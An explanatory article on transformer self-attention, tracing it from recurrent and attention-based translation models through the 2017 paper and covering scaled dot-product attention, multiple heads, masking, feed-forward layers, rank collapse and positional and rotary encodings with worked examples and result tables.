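# Transformer self-attention: why an architecture built for translation became the basis of modern deep learning

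## What was the transformer built for, and what came before it?

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017 for translating text. Almost all large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use some version of it, and so do many systems that handle images, speech or recommendations. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe it as the de facto standard for processing sequences. Its central operation is self-attention, in which every element of the input draws directly on every other. The networks it displaced passed information along the input step by step. Researchers disagree about why a translation system became so widely used. The reason may be self-attention itself, the design's fit to chips that do many calculations at once, the practice of training on enormous datasets,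 or the lack of an equally well-tested rival.

### Networks, tokens and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The smaller of the two main translation models of 2017 had 65 million of them, and the larger had 213 million. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, called vectors, combines them using its own parameters, and passes new vectors to the next layer. Text must therefore be converted to numbers first. Software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. The English–German system of 2017 had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, and its smaller version used 512 numbers for each embedding.

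Training sets the parameters, which start out random. At each point in a text, the network gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training loss measures how far off it was. For language, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An algorithm adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats with the next batch of text. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Many systems today go through pretraining, a long first round of training on a large general dataset, before being adapted to a task. Most translation systems of the mid-2010s skipped pretraining and learned only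 from sentences paired with their translations.

Before 2017 most work on sequences relied on recurrent networks, which take in one token at a time and carry a memory of fixed size. In the simplest version the memory after token t is

sₜ = σ(W sₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

where xₜ is the embedding of the current token, sₜ₋₁ the previous memory, W and U tables of parameters, and σ a function that keeps the numbers within bounds. Irie and Gershman note that nobody uses this version as it stands. During training the correction signal has to travel back through every step, and it tends to shrink along the way, so that the network learns little from distant words. The long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network from 1997, eases the problem with a second memory and a set of gates, small learned switches that control what the memory keeps and what it drops. Even so, a computer cannot work out the memory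 after word 40 until it has the memory after word 39.

A convolutional network avoids this step-by-step processing by applying the same small filter at every position in the input at once. However, a filter five tokens wide combines only five adjacent tokens. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* that six stacked layers of such filters cover 25 tokens, so a network of that depth cannot combine information from words further apart.

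### Translation through a single vector

Until about 2014, the leading translation systems were phrase-based. They assembled sentences using many separately tuned parts, including large tables of phrases. Several groups then tried to do the whole job with one neural network in two halves. The encoder, a recurrent network, turns the source sentence into a single vector. The decoder, usually a second recurrent network, produces the translation one word at a time, based on that vector and the words already produced. Both halves train together on human translations. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes a network with 384 million parameters that represented each source sentence, whatever its length, with 8,000 numbers.

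Researchers score such systems with BLEU, which counts how many of the words and short word sequences in the machine's output also occur in a professional reference translation, and penalizes output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher being better. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, found that their encoder–decoder scored 20.99 on English–French sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on sentences of all lengths. A phrase-based system scored 32.00 and 33.30 respectively. Given a long sentence about reconciling access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools, the network produced fluent French about the rights of the child and a blood-collection company. Cho and colleagues suspected that a vector of fixed size did not have enough capacity for a long, complicated sentence. However,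 they had trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, so unfamiliar lengths may explain some of the decline. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) proposes working around the problem by cutting the sentence into short clauses and translating those.

Sutskever and colleagues, by contrast, found that their LSTMs handled long sentences well when they fed in the source sentence backwards. This raised a single network's score from 26.17 to 30.59. Reversal puts the first words of the source near the first words of the translation, and these short connections make training easier. Combining the predictions of five such networks raised the score to 34.81, above the phrase-based baseline of 33.30. A larger vector and easier training could therefore relieve the bottleneck considerably, but researchers still had to choose the vector's size before knowing how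 long the sentences would be.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the single vector. Their encoder keeps one vector hⱼ for every source word j, built by one recurrent network running forwards and another running backwards, so that hⱼ reflects the word and its surroundings. Before the decoder produces word i of the translation, a small network compares the decoder's current memory sᵢ₋₁ with each hⱼ and gives a score eᵢⱼ. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average:

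αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)  and  cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Computing a different average cᵢ for every word of the translation is called attention. The training data doesn't mark which source word matches which target word. The network learns the weights along with everything else, which is possible because every step of the calculation is smooth enough for the correction signal to pass through. In translating "European Economic Area", the network put its weight on "Area" while producing *zone*, then on "Economic" for *économique* and "European" for *européenne*. To translate "the man" as *l'homme*, it drew on "man" as well as "the", because it needed "man" to choose *l'* over *le* or *la*.

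Bahdanau and colleagues trained their model and a plain encoder–decoder on the same data with the same procedure. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75, and quality held steady on test sentences of 50 words and more. Longer training raised the score to 28.45. Sutskever's single reversed network scored higher, at 30.59, without attention, but it had far more parameters and a larger vocabulary, so the comparison between Bahdanau's two models is better evidence for attention. Bahdanau and colleagues also mentioned the possibility of pretraining an encoder on a much larger body of text in one language, but did not try it.

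### Attention within one sequence

In all these systems, attention connected a translation to its source, while recurrent networks still carried information within each text. The next idea, which developed in stages, was to let the elements of a single text attend to one another.

In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) trained a network to answer questions about short stories. The network turned the question into a vector and each sentence of the story into two vectors. It compared the question vector with the first vector of each sentence, used a softmax to turn the match scores into weights, and took a weighted average of the second vectors. It then added that average to the question vector and repeated the process. On questions whose answers depended on two separate facts, the error rate was 62.0% with one round, 15.6% with two and 14.0% with three. The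 stacked layers of a transformer work in a way close to these rounds, with each layer matching on one set of vectors and averaging another.

Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, added attention to the LSTM itself. An ordinary LSTM uses only its latest memory, but theirs kept a memory slot for every word so far and, at each new word, took a weighted average over all the earlier slots. They called this intra-attention. On a standard test of predicting the next word in English text, it cut perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) from 115 to 108 for networks of the same memory size. The network was still recurrent, so it had to process words in order.

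Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) dropped the recurrence in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model uses attention to align the words of the two sentences, compares each word with what it aligned to and adds up the results, and a computer can process all the words at the same time. With 382,000 parameters it matched the 86.3% accuracy that Cheng's network reached with 3.4 million, and an optional step of attention within each sentence raised it to 86.8%. The basic version ignored word order, and the optional step took it in only as rough distances. Neither version detected the contradiction between horses pulling a carriage with a dog inside and horses riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. One of the four researchers, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed replacing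 recurrent networks with self-attention in translation.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, dates the first kind of transformer to his 1991 work on fast-weight networks, in which one network keeps rewriting another's connections so that they act as a short-term memory. akmaier describes the claim and its limits in a June 2026 blog post, *Five Months in Munich*. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that these networks are formally equivalent to linearised self-attention, a later variant without the softmax. The claim therefore covers an ancestor of the matching-and-averaging step, but not the softmax attention of 2017 or the design around it.

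### The 2017 paper

By the spring of 2017, convolutional networks had overtaken recurrent ones in translation. ConvS2S, the model of Gehring and colleagues, already had attention in every decoder layer, position information added to its embeddings, and shortcuts around its layers, all of which the transformer also has. Going from one attention layer to five slowed its training by only about 4%. ConvS2S used convolution only to combine words within the same sentence.

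Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced recurrence and convolution with self-attention. Their transformer keeps the encoder and decoder, and the decoder still attends to the encoder's output much as in Bahdanau's system. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, the announcement on Google's research blog, illustrated the difference with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network must process the words between "bank" and "river" one at a time before it can use "river" to work out what "bank" means, whereas self-attention can connect the two words in one step, however far apart they are.

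Vaswani and colleagues trained on about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, using one machine with eight GPUs (graphics processors, chips that do a great many calculations at once). The smaller base model took 12 hours and the big model 3.5 days. They set their results beside published ones:

| English–German system | BLEU | Estimated training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S, single model | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
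| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big model's 28.4 was just over 2 points above the best earlier ensemble. BLEU scores from different papers need to be compared with caution, because Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that common ways of preparing the reference text can shift the result by as much as 1.8 points. The big model's lead is slightly larger than that, as is the base model's lead of 2.1 points over a single ConvS2S. The base model's lead over the best earlier ensemble is only about 1 point, so it might be due to differences in preparation. The transformer paper gives its English–French score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another, so the German result is the better one to use.

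The base model used about a third of the training compute of a single ConvS2S model and scored higher, which is the strongest result in the table. The big model, which set the record, used 2.4 times as much as that ConvS2S model, and its compute was low only in comparison with the ensembles. Vaswani and colleagues estimated these figures rather than counting operations. They multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for each type of chip; for ConvS2S, that meant 18.5 days on one GPU at 6 trillion operations a second. This method counts a chip's idle capacity as compute used, so the figures reflect both how much arithmetic a design needs and how well it keeps the hardware busy. Better use of hardware was a large part of the case for dropping recurrence.

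The paper's only experiment outside translation is on parsing English sentences. In the conclusion, Vaswani and colleagues say they plan to extend the transformer to inputs and outputs other than text, such as images, audio and video. According to Uszkoreit, work on images and video had already begun by the end of August 2017.

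## How does a transformer turn its input into its output?

The 2017 transformer takes in a source sentence and the part of the translation produced so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To do this, it passes the text through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Vaswani and colleagues used six blocks in the encoder and six in the decoder.

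The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. It adds a positional encoding, a vector of the same length that depends on the token's place in the sentence, because attention alone ignores order. Every layer then replaces each token's vector with an updated one of the same length. For a sentence of n tokens, these vectors form a table X with n rows and 512 columns.

### One attention step

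Attention starts by multiplying X by three tables of parameters, W^Q, W^K and W^V, which training has set. This gives every token three new, shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens to decide how much weight each of them gets, then averages their values using those weights. The whole calculation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

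Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. Each query and key is a vector of dₖ numbers. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ is an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

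In this example, a transformer processes the phrase "the river bank". The vectors are invented and have two numbers each, so dₖ is 2. To compute the new vector for "bank", the model uses that word's query, (2, 0).

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product with (2, 0) | Divided by √2 | Weight | Weight without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.016 |
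| river | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 | 0.867 |
| bank | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 | 0.117 |

The softmax computes the weights by taking the exponential of each scaled score, which gives 1, 16.9 and 4.1, and dividing each by their total, 22.0. The output is 0.045 × (1, 0) + 0.768 × (0, 1) + 0.187 × (1, 1), or about (0.23, 0.95). The new vector for "bank" therefore consists mostly of the value of "river". The same multiplication also produces the new vectors for "the" and "river", because no row of the table depends on another row's result.

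Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product over the small scoring network in Bahdanau's attention because the dot product can use computers' very fast code for multiplying tables of numbers, so it runs faster and uses less memory.

### The division by √dₖ

In the example, leaving out the division raises the largest weight from 0.768 to 0.867, and the output becomes about (0.13, 0.98). The change is small because the vectors have only two numbers. Real queries and keys are longer, and their dot products are larger. Suppose that the numbers in a query and a key are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of two such numbers also has mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product adds up dₖ of these products, so its variance is dₖ, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves step by step. In the 2017 model, dₖ is 64, so the scores would have a standard deviation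 of 8. Dividing by √dₖ brings the standard deviation back to 1 for vectors of any length.

Large scores are a problem for learning because the correction signal for W^Q and W^K passes through the attention weights, and it shrinks if the weights barely respond to their scores. A weight α changes with its own score at a rate of α(1 − α). Suppose a query is compared with two keys, and their dot products differ by 8. Without the division, the weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the rate is about 0.0003. Dividing by 8 reduces the difference to 1, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the rate is about 0.2. The division also weakens the signal eightfold, to about 0.025, but this is still some 70 times stronger than without it.

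*Echo* (2026) generalizes this by showing that an attention output can change with its query by at most 2(1 − m)/√dₖ times the sizes of the key and value tables, where m is the largest weight. As m approaches 1, this limit falls to zero, and training stops adjusting the query. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) places the danger early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected this explanation, based on an earlier finding that a small scoring network did better than unscaled dot products when the vectors had many dimensions. Sharp weights aren't harmful in themselves. In Vaswani and colleagues' trained model, two heads put nearly all the weight for the word "its" on very few words, apparently to identify what "its" referred to.

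### Several heads

A single attention step gives each token one set of weights, so it produces one average. If a verb needs information from both its subject and its object, the average blends the two. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight attention steps, called attention heads, side by side in each layer. Each head computes its own weights using its own W^Q, W^K and W^V, each of which reduces a token's vector from 512 numbers to 64. The model joins the eight results into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another table of parameters, W^O, to mix them. Because each head works on shorter vectors, eight heads take about as much computation as one full-size head.

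The trained heads did different things. In the fifth of the six encoder layers, several heads connected "making" with the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase "making ... more difficult".

### The mask and the link to the source

The 2017 model uses attention in three places. In the encoder, every source token attends to all the others, both earlier and later. The decoder needs a restriction because it must predict the next token. During training, it receives the whole correct translation, shifted by one position, and predicts all the tokens at once. Without a restriction, it could copy each answer from the next position in its input.

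A mask enforces this restriction. Before the softmax, the model replaces the score of every later token with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get zero weight and the weights of the rest still sum to 1. If "river" came after "bank" in the example, the mask would hide it, and the weights for "the" and "bank" would become 0.196 and 0.804. In a table of the masked weights, only entries on or below the diagonal can be nonzero.

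After its masked self-attention, each decoder block has a second attention layer, which connects the translation to its source. The queries come from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder's final output. The weights form a table with a row for each token of the translation and a column for each token of the source. This layer needs no mask, because the whole source sentence is known from the start.

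### The feed-forward layer

Each attention head averages its values using positive weights that add up to 1, so its output always lies between those values. In the example, no query could produce an output outside the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Once the weights are fixed, the rest of the calculation only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, and any number of such steps in a row is equivalent to a single one.

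The feed-forward layer does something different. It takes one token's vector x at a time and computes

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of parameters. The first multiplication expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, max(0, ·) sets the negative ones to zero, and the second multiplication brings the vector back to 512. Setting negatives to zero means that different inputs switch different parts of the layer on and off, which plain multiplication and addition can't do. The layer uses the same parameters for every token in the sentence, but each block has its own.

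Each feed-forward layer in the 2017 base model has about 2.1 million parameters, compared with about 1.05 million for a self-attention layer with all its heads.

### Residual connections and normalisation

Each attention and feed-forward layer adds its output to its input through a shortcut called a residual connection. If the layer computes f(x), the block passes on x + f(x), which keeps the original vector, so the layer only has to learn a useful change to it. During training, the correction signal can also travel back along the shortcut without passing through the layer. Vectors must have the same length to be added, so every layer in the base model outputs vectors of 512 numbers.

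Layer normalisation follows the addition. It subtracts the mean of the 512 numbers in each token's vector, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the results using learned parameters. This keeps the numbers in a steady range as they pass from layer to layer. Many later models normalise before each layer instead of after it.

### From the last vector to the next token

After the sixth decoder block, the model takes the dot product of the vector at the last position with every token embedding in the vocabulary, using the same table that it uses to embed tokens. A softmax then turns the results into probabilities for the next token. When the model translates, the decoder runs again after each new token. Vaswani and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring partial translations at each step and chose the best one at the end.

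### The 2017 ablations

An ablation changes or removes one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. Vaswani and colleagues trained variants of their base model on English–German translation and scored them on a development set, a set of sentences kept for making design choices. The scores are therefore lower than the 27.3 the base model reached on the final test.

| Change to the base model | BLEU | Perplexity | Parameters (millions) |
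|---|---|---|---|
| None (8 heads of 64, feed-forward width 2,048, 6 blocks) | 25.8 | 4.92 | 65 |
| 1 head of 512 | 24.9 | 5.29 | 65 |
| 4 heads of 128 | 25.5 | 5.00 | 65 |
| 16 heads of 32 | 25.8 | 4.91 | 65 |
| 32 heads of 16 | 25.4 | 5.01 | 65 |
| 8 heads, queries and keys cut to 32 | 25.4 | 5.01 | 60 |
| 8 heads, queries and keys cut to 16 | 25.1 | 5.16 | 58 |
| Feed-forward width 1,024 | 25.4 | 5.12 | 53 |
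| Feed-forward width 4,096 | 26.2 | 4.75 | 90 |
| 2 blocks in each half | 23.7 | 6.11 | 36 |

Using one head instead of eight lowered the BLEU score by 0.9, and using 32 heads lowered it by 0.4. Shortening the queries and keys also lowered the score, which Vaswani and colleagues took to suggest that judging whether two tokens match is hard and that a dot product may be too simple for it. The table gives one score per variant and doesn't show how much scores vary between runs, so a gap of 0.4 is weak evidence. Perplexity also got worse, however, which makes the pattern more believable.

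There is also a theoretical reason to expect an intermediate number of heads to work best. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) finds that splitting a fixed total key size across heads reduces interference between the different relations a layer must represent, but that heads with very short keys can express too little.

A network may need many attention heads to learn well but few once it is trained. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads they removed had specialised roles that often made linguistic sense. Michel (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that some layers of trained models could work with a single head, and gave early evidence that part of the benefit of many heads arises during training.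 A head's attention weights do not reliably show how important it is. According to the 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

All these experiments resized or thinned out parts of the block. None of the 2017 variants removed the feed-forward layers or the residual connections altogether, so they don't show whether attention would work without them.

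### Attention on its own

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that, in a stack made only of attention layers, the vectors of all the tokens converge on the same vector as the stack gets deeper. They called this rank collapse, because a table whose rows are all identical has rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero table can have. A network in that state can't distinguish one input token from another.

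The cause is repeated averaging, which does more damage with each layer. Let s be the spread of the token vectors, meaning how far they are from being identical. One attention layer leaves a spread of at most c × s³, where c depends on the sizes of the parameter tables, the number of heads and √dₖ. If c is 1 and the spread starts at 0.1, it is at most 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. Similar tokens have similar queries and similar keys, so the differences between their scores shrink with the square of the spread. The resulting weights are nearly equal, and attention uses them to average vectors that are also nearly equal, which contributes the third factor of s.

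The theorem guarantees collapse only if the parameters are small enough, so Dong and colleagues also tested real models. They switched off the residual connections in BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models built from transformer blocks, and ran 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through them. The vectors collapsed quickly in all three, both before and after training.

Residual connections prevent this collapse by giving information routes that skip layers. Dong and colleagues broke a network down into all its possible routes. A network of six layers with two heads each has 729: 64 pass through an attention head in every layer, 12 pass through only one head, and one skips every layer, leaving the input unchanged. In trained networks, routes through a single head reached more than 80% accuracy on a memorisation task with two possible labels, while long routes did little better than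 guessing. Feed-forward layers have a weaker effect in the proof, where they can slow the collapse by increasing the constant c. They didn't visibly help in the tests on real models, but Dong and colleagues cautioned that removing the residual connections had given those layers inputs unlike any they had trained on.

Later work has corrected some of the details. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, constructed networks in which layer normalisation keeps the tokens apart, refuting Dong and colleagues' conclusion that it plays no role in collapse. They also extended the collapse result to masked attention. A decoder's tokens still collapse despite the mask, because every token can attend to the first one. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proved that with residual connections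 an attention layer almost always raises the rank of a collapsed table, even without feed-forward layers.

Rank is a rough measure, though, since a table of vectors that differ only in the sixth decimal place can have full rank. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, instead calculated how similar the token vectors become in an untrained transformer. If the scores are small, the weights are nearly equal, and the token vectors become alike unless the residual connections are strong enough for the network's depth. If the scores are large, each token's weights concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens whatever the input. Giorlandino and Goldt trained a 60-layer model from starting points with each of these problems, and it failed to learn from any of them, but it learned when it started with small scores and strong residual connections.

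Dividing by √dₖ keeps scores small, which protects learning but moves attention towards plain averaging. The residual connections then keep this averaging from erasing the differences between tokens. Losing these differences would also harm training directly, as Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues showed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), because the correction signal for queries and keys vanishes once the vectors have collapsed.

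### What "attention is all you need" leaves out

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) showed that attention could replace recurrence and convolution in translation, but its title is wrong as a description of the transformer, which also depends on feed-forward layers and residual connections. The feed-forward layer holds about two thirds of an encoder block's parameters. The residual connections have no parameters, but they keep the token representations from becoming nearly identical in a deep stack.

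Whether the feed-forward layers are strictly necessary is a harder question. Cirrincione argues that they are irreplaceable, because they create new features that no stack of attention layers could. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, tested the matter by training small language models without them. The models kept their residual connections and normalisation. Removing the feed-forward layers also removes parameters and computation, so a single comparison would be misleading, and the study compared a 20-layer attention-only model with three standard ones:

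| Standard model matched on | Its size | Lead over the attention-only model (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 87 million parameters | 0.47 |
| Training compute | 43 million parameters | 0.26 |
| Number of parameters | 24 million parameters, in 4 blocks | 0.006 |

The lead is the difference in average loss. The attention-only model's perplexity was about 60% higher at equal depth and about 30% higher at equal compute. At equal parameters the two models performed almost equally, although the 0.006 lead comes from two of three pairs of runs, because a standard model became unstable late in the third. Attention layers can therefore replace feed-forward layers if the network has many more of them, but at equal parameters the attention-only model needed about twice as much compute per token. This is a strong practical reason to keep feed-forward layers, even if they can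 be replaced in principle.

The remaining gap was largest where the preceding text gave little help and the answer had to come from the parameters. This fits the mathematics, since an attention-only network given a single token has nothing to mix and can do little more than multiply and add. On ordinary educational web text, the gap rose to 0.04, within the range Ndubuaku and colleagues had predicted before the run. The largest model had only 87 million parameters, and they expect a wider gap for larger models on text that requires more stored knowledge.

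Residual connections were far less replaceable. Removing them from an attention-only model raised the loss by 0.75, which more than doubled the perplexity. Training also broke down without a step that normalises queries and keys before comparing them, which the 2017 model did not have.

Some work suggests that the feed-forward part deserves more study than it has received. Gerber (2025), in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, found that language models with three-layer feed-forward networks and fewer blocks reached a lower training loss than models with the standard two-layer design, with fewer parameters and in less time.

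Some parts of the attention layers also matter more than others. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) left W^Q and W^K at their random starting values and trained everything else. The average loss rose from 2.78 to 3.07 on Wikipedia text and from 3.05 to 3.16 on educational web text. When they instead replaced the attention weights with fixed random numbers that ignored the input, the losses were 3.73 and 4.08. The gap was largest on a task that asked the model to find the number paired with a given key earlier in the sequence. The standard transformer got every answer right, the version with random queries and keys got 97%, and the version with fixed weights got 11%. Looking something up in the input requires attention weights that depend on what the tokens are, and random queries and keys still produce such weights.

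## What does self-attention assume about its input?

Without its positional encoding, the encoder of the 2017 transformer could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Both sentences have the same three embeddings, and therefore the same queries, keys and values. The encoder compares the query for "dog" with the same keys in both sentences, so it computes the same weights and the same average. "Dog" would therefore have the same vector in both.

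The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let P be a table of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row and column, that puts the rows of another table in a new order. Reordering the tokens turns Q, K and V into PQ, PK and PV, and attention then gives

softmax(PQKᵀPᵀ / √dₖ) PV = P softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) PᵀPV = P softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

In the score table, P reorders the rows and Pᵀ reorders the columns. The softmax handles each row separately, and a score's weight doesn't depend on its position in the row, so P and Pᵀ can move outside the softmax. Pᵀ then cancels the P that reorders the values. The outputs are therefore the original outputs in the new order, a property called permutation equivariance. Feed-forward layers, residual connections and normalisation treat each token separately, so a whole encoder has the same property and handles its input as an unordered set.

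A decoder's mask breaks this symmetry. A masked layer lets "dog" attend only to itself in "dog bites man", but to all three words in "man bites dog". As van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues (2025) note in *A Circular Argument*, masked transformers can recover absolute positions without any positional encoding. Most language models still use one.

### Supplying the order

Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector made of sines and cosines of the token's position p:

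PE(p, 2i) = sin(p / 10000^(2i/512)) and PE(p, 2i+1) = cos(p / 10000^(2i/512))

Each value of i gives a pair of numbers that behaves like a clock hand, turning at a steady speed as p grows. The fastest hand completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 60,000. Moving k places turns each hand by a fixed angle, whatever the starting point. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would make it easy for the model to attend by relative position. They also tried learning a separate vector for every position, which gave nearly identical results. They kept the sines and cosines because these might also work on sentences longer than any in training, whereas a learned table has no vectors for positions beyond its last row.

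Both methods encode absolute positions, but the point from which positions are counted is often arbitrary. "River bank" means the same on the first page of a book as on the last. Relative encodings therefore make the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reviews several. One, from 2018, adds a trained vector to the keys and values for each distance, and treats all distances beyond a cutoff alike. The language model T5 adds a trained number directly to the score.

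### Rotary encoding

Su and colleagues proposed a different method, which rotates queries and keys instead of adding anything to them. Take a query and a key of two numbers each and picture them as arrows in a plane. The query has length |q| and points at angle a, and the key has length |k| and points at angle b. Their dot product is |q| |k| cos(b − a). Now rotate the query of the token at position m by the angle mθ, and the key of the token at position n by nθ. Rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so the score becomes

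|q| |k| cos((b + nθ) − (a + mθ)) = |q| |k| cos(b − a + (n − m)θ)

The positions now appear only as the difference n − m. Moving both tokens 100 places forward adds 100θ to each angle, and the additions cancel.

In the earlier example, the query of "bank" and the key of "river" were both (2, 0), so their dot product was 4. If θ is 30°, the score is 3.46 when the words are adjacent, 0 when they are three places apart and −4 when they are six apart. At twelve places it is 4 again, so a single pair of numbers gives the same score at a distance of twelve as at zero. Real heads avoid this by using many pairs that turn at different speeds. With queries of 64 numbers, Su and colleagues' formula turns the fastest of the 32 pairs by 57° per token, while the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens to make a full turn.

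Su and colleagues argued that rotary scores decrease with distance, which would suit language, but they proved this only for an upper limit on the score. Van de Geijn and colleagues cite later work that found the decrease only when query and key are the same. When they differ, the formula can give a peak farther away. For example, if b − a is 60° and θ is 30°, the score peaks at a key two places back, so a head can learn to favour that distance over nearer ones.

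The research group EleutherAI compared three encodings in its 2021 post *Rotary Embeddings*, using otherwise similar language models:

| Encoding | Loss, about 125 million parameters | Loss, about 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| T5's relative positions | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

The two columns use different web and text collections, so results are comparable only within a column. The larger models had trained on only about 8 billion tokens, and rotary models learn faster early on, so the gap might narrow with longer training. Rotating the queries and keys in every layer added 1–3% to the running time.

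### From a line to a plane

A token cut from an image has both a column and a row. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) separates positional encoding into two functions, one that assigns each token a position in some space and one that turns that position into numbers. Moving from text to images changes the space but not the attention layer.

The usual solution, axial rotary encoding, splits each query and key in half. It rotates the pairs in one half according to x and those in the other half according to y. The score is the sum of a part that depends on the horizontal distance and a part that depends on the vertical distance. Rotating every pair by (x + y)θ would fail, because all tokens on the same diagonal would get the same rotation. EleutherAI suggested using the axial split for timing and pitch in music.

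Axial encoding handles horizontal and vertical position separately, so it captures horizontal and vertical patterns better than slanted ones. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (2024) therefore rotates each pair of features by θˣx + θʸy and learns both speeds in training, so a pair can respond to distance along a diagonal.

Van de Geijn and colleagues tested whether rotary encoding works in images because it depends strictly on distance. A version without this strict dependence learned at least as well as the standard ones. Another version kept it but rotated all pairs of coordinates at the same speed, and did better than learned position vectors but worse than the other rotary methods. For images, at least, having a range of speeds seems to matter more than following the exact distance rule.

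### Three designs compared

An architecture's inductive bias is what it assumes about its data before training. Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and attention differ in how much they assume.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Learned in training | Computed from each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Which neighbours each token combines with | A table of parameters for each neighbour, the same at every place | No connection weights |
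| Recurrent network | The order of reading | An update rule, the same at every step | A memory of fixed size |
| Self-attention | Only that any token may connect to any other | Tables for queries, keys and values | The weight of every connection |

For a filter three tokens wide, the convolution computes

yᵢ = W₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + W₀xᵢ + W₁xᵢ₊₁

while one attention head computes yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼWxⱼ. The convolution has a separate table for each neighbour, but uses it whatever the tokens contain. The head has one table W for all tokens and scales each contribution by a weight that depends on content. A recurrent network would distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" without any encoding, because it reads "dog" first in one and last in the other.

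### Attention as a generalised convolution

Several heads together can supply the separate tables that one head lacks. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that one attention layer can reproduce any convolution with a K × K filter. The layer needs K² heads, one for each pixel under the filter, and a relative encoding of at least three numbers. It can match only as many output channels (numbers per pixel) as one head outputs, and that number is smaller in ordinary transformers because they divide the vector among their heads.

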